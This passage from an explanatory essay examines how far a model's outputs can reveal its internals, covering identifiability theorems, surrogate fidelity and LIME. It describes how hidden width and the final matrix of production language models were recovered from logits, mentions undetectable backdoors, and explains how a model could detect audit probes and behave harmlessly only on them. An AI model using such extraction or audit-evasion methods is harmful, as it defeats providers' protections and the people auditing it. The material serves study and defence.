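Models that work differently can also choose the same wrong option because it is attractive. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If 80 percent of all wrong answers to a question go to one option, two models that both miss the question will both choose that option 64 percent of the time, even if they have nothing else in common. Tieman and Markou therefore use the other 36 models to estimate how attractive each question's wrong options are, and count only a pair's agreement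 beyond what that attractiveness predicts. A surrogate needs a similar comparison, because the errors it shares with the original are weak evidence of a similarity specific to the two if unrelated models make them too.

### What 3,000 matching queries rule out

Suppose a surrogate and its original agree on 3,000 queries that were drawn at random from the query distribution and not used to fit the surrogate. If the two disagree on a proportion p of that distribution, the probability of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001. The 95 percent upper bound on disagreement is therefore about 0.1 percent, or roughly 3 divided by the number of queries. A service that handles a million such queries a day could still have a thousand daily disagreements. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million queries without a disagreement.

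The bound applies only to the distribution the queries were drawn from. If 1 percent of the queries were in Thai, all the disagreements could be in Thai, and an overall rate of 0.1 percent would then mean disagreement on 10 percent of Thai queries. The bound also fails when someone chooses queries to find a disagreement. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have hidden behaviors that no feasible amount of querying will find.

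### Two inputs that are always equal

A difference can also stay hidden when two inputs always vary together. Suppose a bank's application form has one box for stated income and another for payslip income, and for years clerks have copied the payslip figure into both. The bank's model approves applicants whose stated income is above a threshold, while an analyst's surrogate applies the same threshold to payslip income.

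| Stated income | Payslip income | Original | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | approve | approve |
| low | low | refuse | refuse |
| high | low | approve | refuse |
| low | high | refuse | approve |

Every past application belongs to one of the top two rows, so agreement is 100 percent and kappa is 1. More records wouldn't help, since they would belong to the same two rows. Once applicants fill in the stated income themselves, the systems disagree about everyone whose two figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A single query with unequal incomes, the kind of change that attributions rely on, could have revealed this beforehand.

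The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* extends the problem to experiments that change a model's internal steps. In its example, the model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always both 0 or both 1. The value of x₁ passes through an intermediate step to the output, and x₂ has no effect. A proposed explanation has the same intermediate step but treats x₂ as the cause. If an experimenter sets the intermediate step to 1 while both inputs are 0, the model and the explanation both output 1. The explanation passes every test of this kind although it names the wrong input. The post argues that it therefore counts as valid under definitions like those in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a theory of when a simple causal account faithfully simplifies a complicated model.

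The explanation makes a wrong prediction as soon as the inputs differ. The discussion under the post was about whether this shows that the explanation was already wrong when the inputs were equal. One commenter objected that an explanation always depends on the inputs considered. If an explanation fits a model on n inputs, it is easy to build another model that behaves identically on those inputs but adds 1 to its output on a new one. The explanation then fails on the new input, however good it was before.

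The post's author agreed and found this unsurprising, but complained instead that the explanation misdescribes the model even when the inputs are equal. Another commenter suggested keeping the explanation and adding the condition x₁ = x₂. Models sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all typical inputs and fail on contrived ones, and people need to be able to explain the typical cases. The author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good one.

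The author is right about the example in the post. Nothing connects x₂ to the output on any input, so an explanation that credits x₂ is as wrong for (1, 1) as it is for (1, 0). But the commenter's model shows that the inference fails in general. An explanation can be correct for all n inputs and fail later only because a previously idle part becomes active, as with the unused switch in the gearbox. An analyst cannot tell these cases apart from outputs alone, so a failure outside the tested range is a good reason to re-examine an explanation but does not prove that it was wrong inside that range. The condition is enough for someone who only needs predictions. For example, the bank's surrogate is reliable as long as clerks fill in both boxes.

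### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Trained networks show the same kind of divergence. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer language models on strings of brackets, with twenty types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. An attention head in the second layer does this by comparing lists of numbers, one for each position. Friedman and colleagues reduced each list to a few numbers that captured most of the variation in 1,000 training strings, as an analyst might do to plot them.

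The simplified model used only four numbers per position, yet it made nearly all the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing was familiar. When the pattern was new, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often made different predictions, so an analyst who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

Another simplification, which made the head attend to a single position instead of several, produced the opposite error. The simplified model matched the original closely except on strings nested more deeply than those in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

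The team also trained larger models on Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that helps to repeat words from earlier in the code. With that head simplified, the model kept 75 percent of the original's correct predictions of such words in Java, but as few as 61 percent in another language. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, so unfamiliar inputs do not always make the outputs diverge.

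Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps the features that vary most in the sample and loses weaker ones that matter for other inputs. In the bracket models, it preserved whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which may be enough for familiar strings, but lost finer detail that the original model used on unfamiliar ones. If that is right, the simplified account was incomplete even on familiar strings, although the omission did not affect the predictions there.

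The team found the divergence by setting aside whole categories of strings for testing, such as new bracket patterns, greater depths and other programming languages. Testing on a random tenth of the strings would probably have missed it, because those strings would have had the same distribution as the rest.

These experiments used small models and changed one component at a time. The team expected that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger shifts. Two years later, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a far larger model at once and reported a 50 percent match, but that figure still measures fidelity on one query distribution.

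## Checking whether outputs can determine internals

Collecting more queries tightens the bound on how often a surrogate and its original disagree, but for some conclusions no number of queries is enough. An analyst can check for this in advance by assuming that the two systems match on every input and asking whether the conclusion would follow. It wouldn't if the conclusion could be false of another system with the same outputs. An internal feature is identifiable when outputs determine it uniquely, apart from differences that the analyst has declared irrelevant. Mathematicians have worked out what is identifiable in a few kinds of system, all much simpler than a language model.

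### Machines with finitely many states

A box has a button and a lamp, and each press toggles the lamp. The box may have two internal states, one for on and one for off. Or it may count presses from 0 to 3 and start again, lighting the lamp at 1 and 3. No sequence of presses distinguishes the two designs.

The mathematician Edward Moore analyzed such machines in 1956. If no experiment can distinguish two states of a machine, merging them doesn't change any output. In the counting box, 0 merges with 2 and 1 with 3, which leaves the two-state box. Moore proved that, among machines that can get from any state to any other, those with the same behavior reduce to the same minimal form, apart from the names of the states. Outputs therefore identify the minimal form. They support the conclusion that the box tracks whether the number of presses is odd or even, but not that it counts to four.

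Moore also proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing else about it. A third box, for example, might behave like the others for a million presses and then stay dark. Knowing the maximum number of states helps. If two machines with m and n states start from known states and ever differ in their outputs, some sequence of at most m + n − 1 inputs reveals the difference. Five presses are therefore enough to distinguish the two-state box from any box with up to four states that behaves differently. But the bound is too large to be useful for a realistic computer, since a device with 1,000 bits of memory can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹.

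Even the minimal form does not determine how a machine stores its states. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2021) adapts an example from Hanson and Walker in which two tollbooth controllers repeatedly count to eight, one with feedback and one without. They store the count as different bit patterns, so 100 in one corresponds to 111 in the other. An analyst who sees only the tollbooth's outputs can establish that it counts to eight but not whether it uses feedback.

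### Linear systems

In the early 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman obtained similar results for systems whose internal state is a list of numbers. At each step the system updates the list x using the input u, and produces the output y:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)
y(t) = C x(t)

A, B and C are matrices. If the system starts at zero and receives a single input of 1, its outputs from the next step on are CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. Its response to any other sequence of inputs is a sum of scaled and delayed copies of these numbers, so they contain everything we can learn from the outputs.

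Suppose the list has three numbers. The first keeps half its value at each step and adds the input, and the output equals this number. The second is a running total of the first, but nothing else depends on it. The third would add to the output, but no input reaches it, so it stays at zero. In Kalman's terms, the second number is not observable and the third is not controllable. Inputs and outputs determine only the part of a system that is both controllable and observable, which here is the first number. The other two could strongly affect the output if someone rewired the system.

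Some freedom remains even in the controllable and observable part. If one system stores two numbers, p and q, another can store p + q and p − q and adjust its matrices to compensate. In general, any invertible matrix T gives a system with the same outputs, whose matrices are TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹. The Ts cancel in every product, for instance

(CT⁻¹)(TAT⁻¹)(TB) = CAB

Kalman proved that this change of coordinates is the only way the internals can still differ. Outputs determine how many numbers the system needs and how fast its responses fade, because no change of coordinates affects either, but they don't determine whether any component holds p.

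### Uniqueness theorems for neural networks

A unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result, such as tanh, which maps any number to one between −1 and 1. The nonlinearity removes most of the freedom that linear systems have to store values differently and still produce the same outputs. Because tanh acts on each unit separately, a network that stored p + q and p − q in place of p and q would usually produce different outputs.

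In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved an exact version of this for networks with one layer of tanh units between input and output. With a single input x, such a network computes

f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(wᵢx + cᵢ)

where unit i has incoming weight wᵢ, bias cᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ. The theorem excludes networks with redundant units. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists the four ways in which redundancy can arise:

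1. A unit has an outgoing weight of zero.
2. A unit has an incoming weight of zero, so its activation never changes.
3. Two units have the same incoming weight and the same bias.
4. Two units have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases.

If two networks without redundancy compute the same function, they have the same number of units, and one can be turned into the other by reordering units and flipping signs. The signs are free because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so that

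a·tanh(wx) = (−a)·tanh(−wx)

A network with three units therefore has 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent versions, including itself. The differences between these versions don't matter for most purposes, and an analyst who could ignore them would know the whole mechanism.

The freedom is larger for ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any positive number c,

a·ReLU(wx) = (a/c)·ReLU(cwx)

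For example, 6·ReLU(x) and 3·ReLU(2x) both give 30 when x is 5, but the ReLU unit's activation is 5 in the first network and 10 in the second. Outputs can therefore support the claim that the unit switches on when x becomes positive, but not a claim about the size of its activation.

Redundancy does more damage. Suppose someone adds two tanh units to a network that computes 2·tanh(3x):

2·tanh(3x) + 5·tanh(7x) − 5·tanh(7x)

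The new units cancel for every input, and would do so with any other numbers in place of 5 and 7. Infinitely many networks therefore have the same outputs, and they differ by much more than order and sign. They also respond differently to damage, because disabling the last unit adds 5·tanh(7x) to the output. According to Farrugia-Roberts, gradual changes can turn any such network into any equivalent one with the same number of units without altering the outputs along the way. A network without redundant units has no such path to its equivalents.

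Redundancy almost never occurs in networks with randomly chosen weights. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests it may favor redundant networks because they compute comparatively simple functions. Mathematicians can reasonably ignore these exceptions, but an analyst who does so needs a reason to think the original network isn't one.

### Deeper networks and near matches

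In the 1990s Charles Fefferman, working partly with Scott Markel, extended the result to fully connected tanh networks with several layers. According to a review of his 1994 paper *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, perfect knowledge of the outputs specifies the architecture, weights and biases "up to obvious symmetries". An analyst doesn't need to know the number of layers or units beforehand, only that the network belongs to this family. An earlier paper with Markel, *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, requires that all weights and biases be nonzero, that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and that the ratio of two units' weights from the same source not be a simple fraction. The paper remarks that minimal conditions would be preferable.

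In *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) gave these conditions for tanh networks. Every unit must have a path to the output, and no two units that receive the same inputs may have equal or exactly opposite weights and biases. The layers no longer have to be fully connected.

Fefferman's proof considers complex inputs, where tanh becomes infinite at regularly spaced points called singularities. For a single unit a·tanh(wx + c), these lie along a vertical line in the complex plane. The line's position gives c/w, the spacing gives the size of w, and the strength of each singularity gives a/w. Together these determine a, w and c, except that the signs of all three could be reversed at once. In deeper networks the singularities form more complicated patterns, from which the proof recovers the layers in turn.

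Deployed models don't accept complex inputs, so a network's singularities have to be calculated from its outputs on real inputs, which requires knowing those outputs exactly. Adding 0.000001·tanh(1000x) to a network changes no output by more than a millionth, but it adds a unit and a new line of singularities. So even if a perfect match would determine a tanh network's internals, an almost perfect match may not determine them even approximately.

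The outputs must also match on more than a finite sample of inputs. If two tanh networks with real-valued inputs agree over an interval, however short, they agree everywhere, but networks that agree at finitely many points may still differ elsewhere. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that knowing the outputs on a smaller set of inputs can only widen the range of possible networks. Their theorem also gives no method for reconstructing a network.

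Uniqueness fails more badly for some other nonlinearities. A clipped ReLU returns its input between 0 and 1, returns 0 below that range and 1 above it. Vlačić and Bölcskei show that two such units can replace one:

r(x) = ½r(2x) + ½r(2x − 1)

At x = 0.7 the right side is 0.5 + 0.2, which equals the left side. A designer can keep splitting units this way indefinitely, so outputs do not even determine the number of units. For ordinary ReLU, Vlačić and Bölcskei describe a multi-layer network that returns zero for every input, even though no simplification of a single layer would remove it. Other mathematicians have proved uniqueness for certain ReLU networks, but they too exclude exceptional cases.

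### The hidden width of a language model

Outputs reveal one internal feature of many language models. In its last step, a typical model multiplies a list of h numbers, the hidden vector, by a matrix W to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The hidden width h is usually several thousand, while the vocabulary often has tens of thousands of tokens or more.

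Consider a toy model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. If its hidden vector is (u, v), let its logits be (u, v, u + v, u − v). Three prompts might give:

| Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) |
| (2, 3) | (2, 3, 5, −1) |

The third list of logits is twice the first plus three times the second. Every further prompt will also give a combination of the first two, because the model has only two hidden numbers to combine. The rank of the table of logits is the largest number of lists that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others, and it stays at 2 however many prompts someone tries.

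With n prompts, the full table of logits is Q = WH, where H contains the n hidden vectors. The rank of Q cannot exceed h, and it equals h if both W and H have rank h. In practice, rounding errors mean that no list is an exact combination of the others. Researchers therefore look for a sharp drop in the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this method to recover the widths of five out of six open models to within one.

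The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was measured at 757. The team traced the difference to the model itself, whose hidden vectors vary in only 757 dimensions. As in Kalman's linear systems, the outputs revealed the part of the model that was in use.

Carlini and colleagues then applied the method to closed OpenAI models, with the company's permission. The service returned only a few log-probabilities, but it had an option to adjust the scores of chosen tokens, which they used to reconstruct full lists of logits. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and OpenAI confirmed all three. It also confirmed their figures for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo but asked them not to publish the numbers.

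For under 20 dollars, the team also recovered the whole matrix W of ada and babbage, up to a change of coordinates. If G is any invertible matrix, WG and the hidden vector G⁻¹x give the same logits as W and x. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how the logits are further constrained to lie on an ellipsoid. Many models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length, which puts it on a sphere, and W then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. This constraint narrows G from any invertible matrix to a rotation. But a rotation still mixes the coordinates, so an analyst cannot tell from the logits what any single hidden number represents.

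OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes perturbing the logits so that their rank no longer gives the width. A provider could also make the method return a false width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 wide by adding small random components to its last step.

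Knowing the width explains little about a model's mechanism, but it can refute some hypotheses about it. If an analyst suspects that a closed model is a retrained copy of an open model with width 4,096, finding a rank of 5,120 in undisguised logits rules that out. Finding 4,096 would be much weaker evidence that it is a copy, since many unrelated models share that width. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past the last layer, because nonlinearities separate the earlier layers from the output.

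### How many trials a claim needs

Many claims about internals concern something looser than a full set of weights, such as whether a network has feedback. For these, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many trials an experimenter needs. They start from every mechanism that would make the claim false and look for the one that the experiment has most trouble distinguishing from the actual mechanism. The information distance to it is

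D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ D(Pₐ‖P′ₐ)

Here a is an action the experimenter can take, such as setting certain inputs and recording certain units, and wₐ is the share of trials that use it. Pₐ is the distribution of results from the actual mechanism, and P′ₐ is the distribution from a mechanism θ′ under which the claim would be false. D is the KL divergence. The experimenter picks the mix of actions that best distinguishes the actual mechanism from whichever θ′ is closest to it under that mix.

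Suppose the experimenter will accept a probability α of asserting the claim when it is false. He and colleagues prove that any test that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.1, that is 3.0/0.1, or about 30 trials. With D* = 0.001 it is about 3,000. If D* = 0, no number is enough, because a test that asserts a false claim at most 5 percent of the time will also assert this true one at most 5 percent of the time.

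Suppose a recorded unit is on in 70 percent of trials under the actual mechanism and in 50 percent under the closest alternative. Then D* is 0.7·ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082, so the minimum is about 36 trials.

The earlier bound from 3,000 matching queries has the same form, since ruling out disagreement on 0.1 percent of queries corresponds to a D* of about 0.001. More queries help there because D* is positive. But when an analyst tries to rule out cancelling units by comparing outputs, D* is exactly 0, so more queries don't help.

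D* depends on which alternatives the experimenter includes. Leaving out a plausible mechanism can make D* too large and the experiment look less demanding than it is. For small networks, He and colleagues can define the whole set of alternatives mathematically, but for a large model the experimenter has to decide what to include.

### Recurrent and feed-forward twins

He and colleagues built a pair of networks for which D* is 0. The first is recurrent and has four units, each either on or off. At every step, each unit is meant to switch on if an odd number of the other three are on. The units follow this rule with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The input is the starting state of unit 1, and the output is the state of unit 1 two steps later.

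After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 have each read unit 1. Together they have also read the starting state of every unit except unit 1 twice. When unit 1 reads all three at the second step, these pairs cancel, because adding the same state twice doesn't change whether the total is odd or even. The output would equal the input if there were no errors. With errors, it matches the input 57.8 percent of the time, whatever the other units' starting states.

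The second network is a chain without feedback. Unit 2 copies unit 1, and unit 3 copies unit 2, each with a reliability of 0.697. The output, unit 3 after two steps, matches the input if both copies are correct or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.697² + 0.303², again 57.8 percent. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output at this delay can never distinguish the two networks.

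The outputs of the recurrent network and the chain match only at a delay of two steps. For unit 1 of the recurrent network and the corresponding unit of the chain, the largest difference between the output distributions was 0.477 after one step and 0.074 after three, on a scale where 1 would mean no overlap. Reading the output at a different delay would therefore be enough to tell the two apart.

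However, a designer can unfold any recurrent network into a feed-forward network with the same outputs at a chosen delay. Kanai and Ma describe this kind of circuit. Unfolding a four-unit network over two steps takes twelve units, including the starting layer. In 2019 Doerig and colleagues used this unfolding argument against theories that tie consciousness to recurrent structure. One such theory, integrated information theory, uses a score called φ, which measures how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states the least damaging cut would destroy. The recurrent network above has a φ of 0.28 bits, and the chain has a φ of 0.

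Ganesh treats the unfolding argument as a case of Kleiner and Hoel's broader argument that if two systems give the same reports but a theory assigns them different experiences, either the theory or the inference from reports must be wrong. Ganesh replies that theories based only on the abstract pattern of states avoid this problem, because two systems like the tollbooth controllers share that pattern. The reply works if the pattern is Moore's minimal form, which systems with the same behavior share, but it fails for a theory that distinguishes the counting lamp box from the two-state one.

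He and colleagues conclude more narrowly that implementations can't be told apart by behavior alone but can be by other measurements. To test this, they set the starting states of all four units and recorded unit 2 after one step. Suppose units 1 and 3 start on and unit 4 starts off. In the recurrent network, an even number of unit 2's inputs are on, so it switches off with a probability of 80 percent. In the chain, unit 2 copies unit 1 and switches on with a probability of about 70 percent. The two networks' predictions are opposite for half of the possible starting states and nearly the same for the other half.

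The team assumed that the sensor misreads the unit in 10 percent of trials. Each trial then provides about 0.17 nats of evidence on average (nats are the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The expected evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 after roughly 17 trials, or about four if the sensor records all four units. These figures apply when the experimenter is telling apart two fully known networks. Proving that an unknown network has feedback could take many more trials, because the experimenter would have to rule out every possible network without feedback.

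Recording a network's internal states doesn't always determine its φ. If one unit in a four-unit network goes unrecorded, networks whose φ differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical one-step recordings. A surrogate that closely fits internal data can also have the wrong φ. He et al. fitted surrogate networks to about 262,000 transitions between internal states, until the surrogates predicted each transition to within 0.00004 nats. In 1 percent of fits, φ was still wrong by more than 20 percent, because it can jump when a network changes very slightly.

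### Which assumptions hold for deployed models

An analyst usually knows a deployed language model's rough architecture. It is probably a transformer, which is built from attention heads and MLPs, and its last step probably multiplies a hidden vector by a matrix. That is enough for the rank argument if the provider returns enough accurate log-probabilities. The uniqueness theorems of Sussmann, Fefferman, and Vlačić and Bölcskei don't cover transformers, because they concern networks that never multiply activations by one another, as attention does.

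Nobody can verify from outputs that a model has no redundant parts. The 11 unused dimensions in GPT-2 Small suggest that trained models have some.

Equality on every input cannot be tested either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens alone. Prompts also consist of whole tokens, so a user cannot vary an input smoothly over an interval, as the argument for tanh networks requires. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason why methods that exactly recover small ReLU networks do not work on production models. Limited precision is another reason, because a small enough change to a weight will usually leave every reported digit the same.

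Someone who has only a closed model's outputs can check whether they determine the truth of a claim about its internals by trying to build a rival, a model with the same outputs for which the claim's truth differs. They might swap two units, rescale one, add a pair of units that cancel each other, or unfold a loop. If unit 12 responds to Thai and unit 13 doesn't, swapping them makes the claim "unit 12 responds to Thai" false. The claim "some unit responds to Thai" stays true after the swap, but adding a cancelling pair that responds to Thai would make it true of a model that had no such unit before. Neither change affects the outputs, so D* is 0 for both claims.

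An analyst may still have good reason to prefer the mechanism without the cancelling pair, for example because training rarely produces such pairs. But the evidence for that comes from studying how models train, and more queries to this model would not add to it. With access to the weights, the analyst could look for the pair directly or disable one of its units. He et al. use their formula to plan experiments of this kind on circuits in open models.

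## Reading explanations off a fitted surrogate

Few analysts build rival models before they interpret a surrogate. They usually fit one readable model to the original's outputs and treat it as an explanation of the original. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect or generate a sample of inputs.
2. Run the original on each input and record the output.
3. Fit a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree or a short list of weights.
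4. Measure its fidelity, preferably on inputs kept out of the fitting.
5. Read the fitted model, for instance by noting which inputs have the largest weights.

High fidelity in step 4 justifies using the fitted model to predict the original model's outputs on similar inputs. Step 5 goes further by drawing a conclusion about what those outputs depend on, or even how the original model computes them.

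### A tree for the whole model, weights for one prediction

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, mid-1990s) introduced TREPAN, which fits a decision tree to an entire neural network. An ordinary tree-building algorithm has few training examples left when it chooses the questions near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN generates more examples and has the network classify them, so it can use at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. It first extends the tree at the point where this could most increase fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree agrees with the network. If 20 percent of inputs reach a point and the tree disagrees with the network on 30 percent of those, the point's priority is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

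On four datasets, trees with at most 15 questions matched their networks on 85.7 to 95.9 percent of test examples. Agreement was lowest for recognizing promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts. The network was right on 90.6 percent of those examples and the tree on 87.6 percent, so they would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.27. For heart disease, where the tree matched the network on 94.1 percent of examples, kappa is about 0.79.

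A tree like this is a global surrogate, meant to cover all inputs. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a local surrogate to explain a single prediction. It makes altered copies of an input x by removing parts of it, such as words, runs the original on each copy, and chooses the explanation

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

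Here f is the original and G is a family of readable models, usually linear ones. L measures how badly a candidate g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The explanation is the g with the smallest total. For linear models,

L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²
πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts remain, and D is the distance from x. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. For text, Ω is infinite if g uses more than K words and zero otherwise, so it acts as a length limit.

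Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94 percent of held-out posts, but for one post LIME gave large weights to words including "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had evidently learned from message headers. Anyone can check this by deleting "Posting" from the post and running the classifier again.

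LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the parts it divides the input into. For images, it grays out patches, so it cannot explain a model that labels a picture "retro" because the whole picture is sepia. The original model may also be too nonlinear near x for any linear model to match it. LIME can measure how closely the two models match on its altered copies of x, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the result to the user.

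### The same weights for AND and OR

A linear surrogate can mislead even when the sample contains every possible input. Suppose a bank asks whether an applicant has a steady job (x₁) and a guarantor (x₂), recording 1 for yes and 0 for no. One bank approves applicants who have both, which is the function AND. Another approves applicants who have at least one, which is OR. An analyst fits a linear model to each, counting all four combinations equally:

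| x₁ | x₂ | AND | Model fitted to AND | OR | Model fitted to OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

The fitted models are −1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 for AND and 1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 for OR. Each of the four predictions is off by 1/4, so the squared errors add up to 1/4. The squared differences between the bank's decisions and their average add up to 3/4. The share of variation the model accounts for, R², is therefore 1 − (1/4)/(3/4) = 2/3 in both cases.

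A chart of the weights would show 1/2 for a job and 1/2 for a guarantor at both banks. But if an applicant with neither then finds a guarantor, the OR bank will grant a loan and the AND bank will refuse again. The fitted models differ only in their constants, −1/4 for the AND bank and 1/4 for the OR bank, which a chart of weights leaves out. LIME's published formula for g has no constant. Without one, the best weights are 1/3 each for AND and 2/3 each for OR, but a reader would be unlikely to guess the rules from them.

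Fitting locally also distinguishes the two functions, although the weights depend on σ. Around an applicant with both a job and a guarantor, with ordinary straight-line distance, a constant term and σ = 1, the weights are 0.73 each for AND and 0.27 each for OR. As σ shrinks, they approach 1 and 0. The OR bank's weights approach 0 because losing only the job or only the guarantor doesn't change the decision. Losing both would change it, so weights near 0 don't mean that neither matters.

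### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that surrogate explanations "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, it could replace it. If it matches only 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and nobody knows which ones. This is a good argument against treating a surrogate as a complete account of the model, but an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, "The bank refuses everyone under 18" may be true of every applicant and still leave out most of the bank's rules.

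Rudin's other, stronger argument is that a surrogate may use completely different features from the original model, even if their predictions are nearly identical. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

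An invented case shows how that could happen. A tool gives a risk score of 1 to everyone under 30 and 0 to everyone else. In the records, half the people in group A are 20 years old and half are 60, while everyone in group B is 40. The linear model

score = 1.5 − age/40 − 0.5·B

where B is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A, fits every record exactly. It seems to show that the tool scores group B half a point lower than group A at the same age, but the tool ignores group membership.

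The opposite error makes a biased model look fair. Suppose the linear formula is the original model. The rule "1 if under 30, otherwise 0" is then a surrogate with perfect fidelity on the records, and an auditor who reads it will find nothing about groups. But the original gives a 40-year-old in group A a score of 0.5 and a 40-year-old in group B a score of 0. The records include no 40-year-old in group A, so to find this difference the auditor would have to make one up and query the original model.

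An owner with something to hide could also choose the most flattering of several surrogates that fit equally well, or tamper with the original model. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* cites a 2020 study by Slack and co-authors, which found that LIME and SHAP, another popular method for scoring inputs, are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Inputs with parts removed often look unlike real ones, so a model could detect them and apply a harmless rule to them while discriminating against real applicants.

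Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. For high-stakes decisions, she would replace the original model with a readable one. She reports that three rules based on age and number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Her advice is sound for a court choosing a tool, but it doesn't help an outsider who has to audit the tool the court already uses.

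### Surrogates as tools for partial understanding

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin by pointing out that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists rely on deliberate distortions called idealizations, such as the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space. But when Sullivan examined whether explanation methods idealize successfully, she found that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations fail in some respects, and she suggested remedies.

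Páez also defends small surrogates, but denies that they are idealizations in either of the usual senses. Physicists introduce Galilean idealizations to make a calculation possible and hope to remove them later, but a surrogate with all the detail restored would be the original model. Aristotelian idealizations leave out whatever makes no difference and keep the true causes. We can't be sure that a surrogate keeps the true causes, since many surrogates with different features may be equally accurate.

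He instead regards a small surrogate as a tool. On his view, people understand a system if they can use it, manipulate it and correctly answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and a false model can give them that ability. He requires that the surrogate approximate the original's performance reasonably well and that user studies confirm that people can interpret it. One of his examples is a decision tree that other researchers extracted from a complex model of diabetes risk. Patients could learn from the tree that lower cholesterol together with less tobacco affects how the model classifies them.

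The invented risk tool shows that the first condition is too weak. The linear surrogate matches the tool on every record and is easy to read, yet it gives the wrong answer about a 40-year-old in group A, so it fails Páez's own standard for understanding. A surrogate should also have to match the original on changed inputs, at least for the changes its users will ask about. With that added condition, his defence works for conclusions about outputs and about which inputs matter. He doesn't extend it to internal parts. He says that surrogates describe what the original computes but not its algorithm, and may not use the same features. Rudin's term "summary of predictions" would describe most of what he defends.

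In 2025, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues showed that people's tendency to overtrust explanations leaves them open to deceptive ones that follow best practice. User studies should therefore compare people's predictions with what the original model does, rather than only asking them whether they understand.

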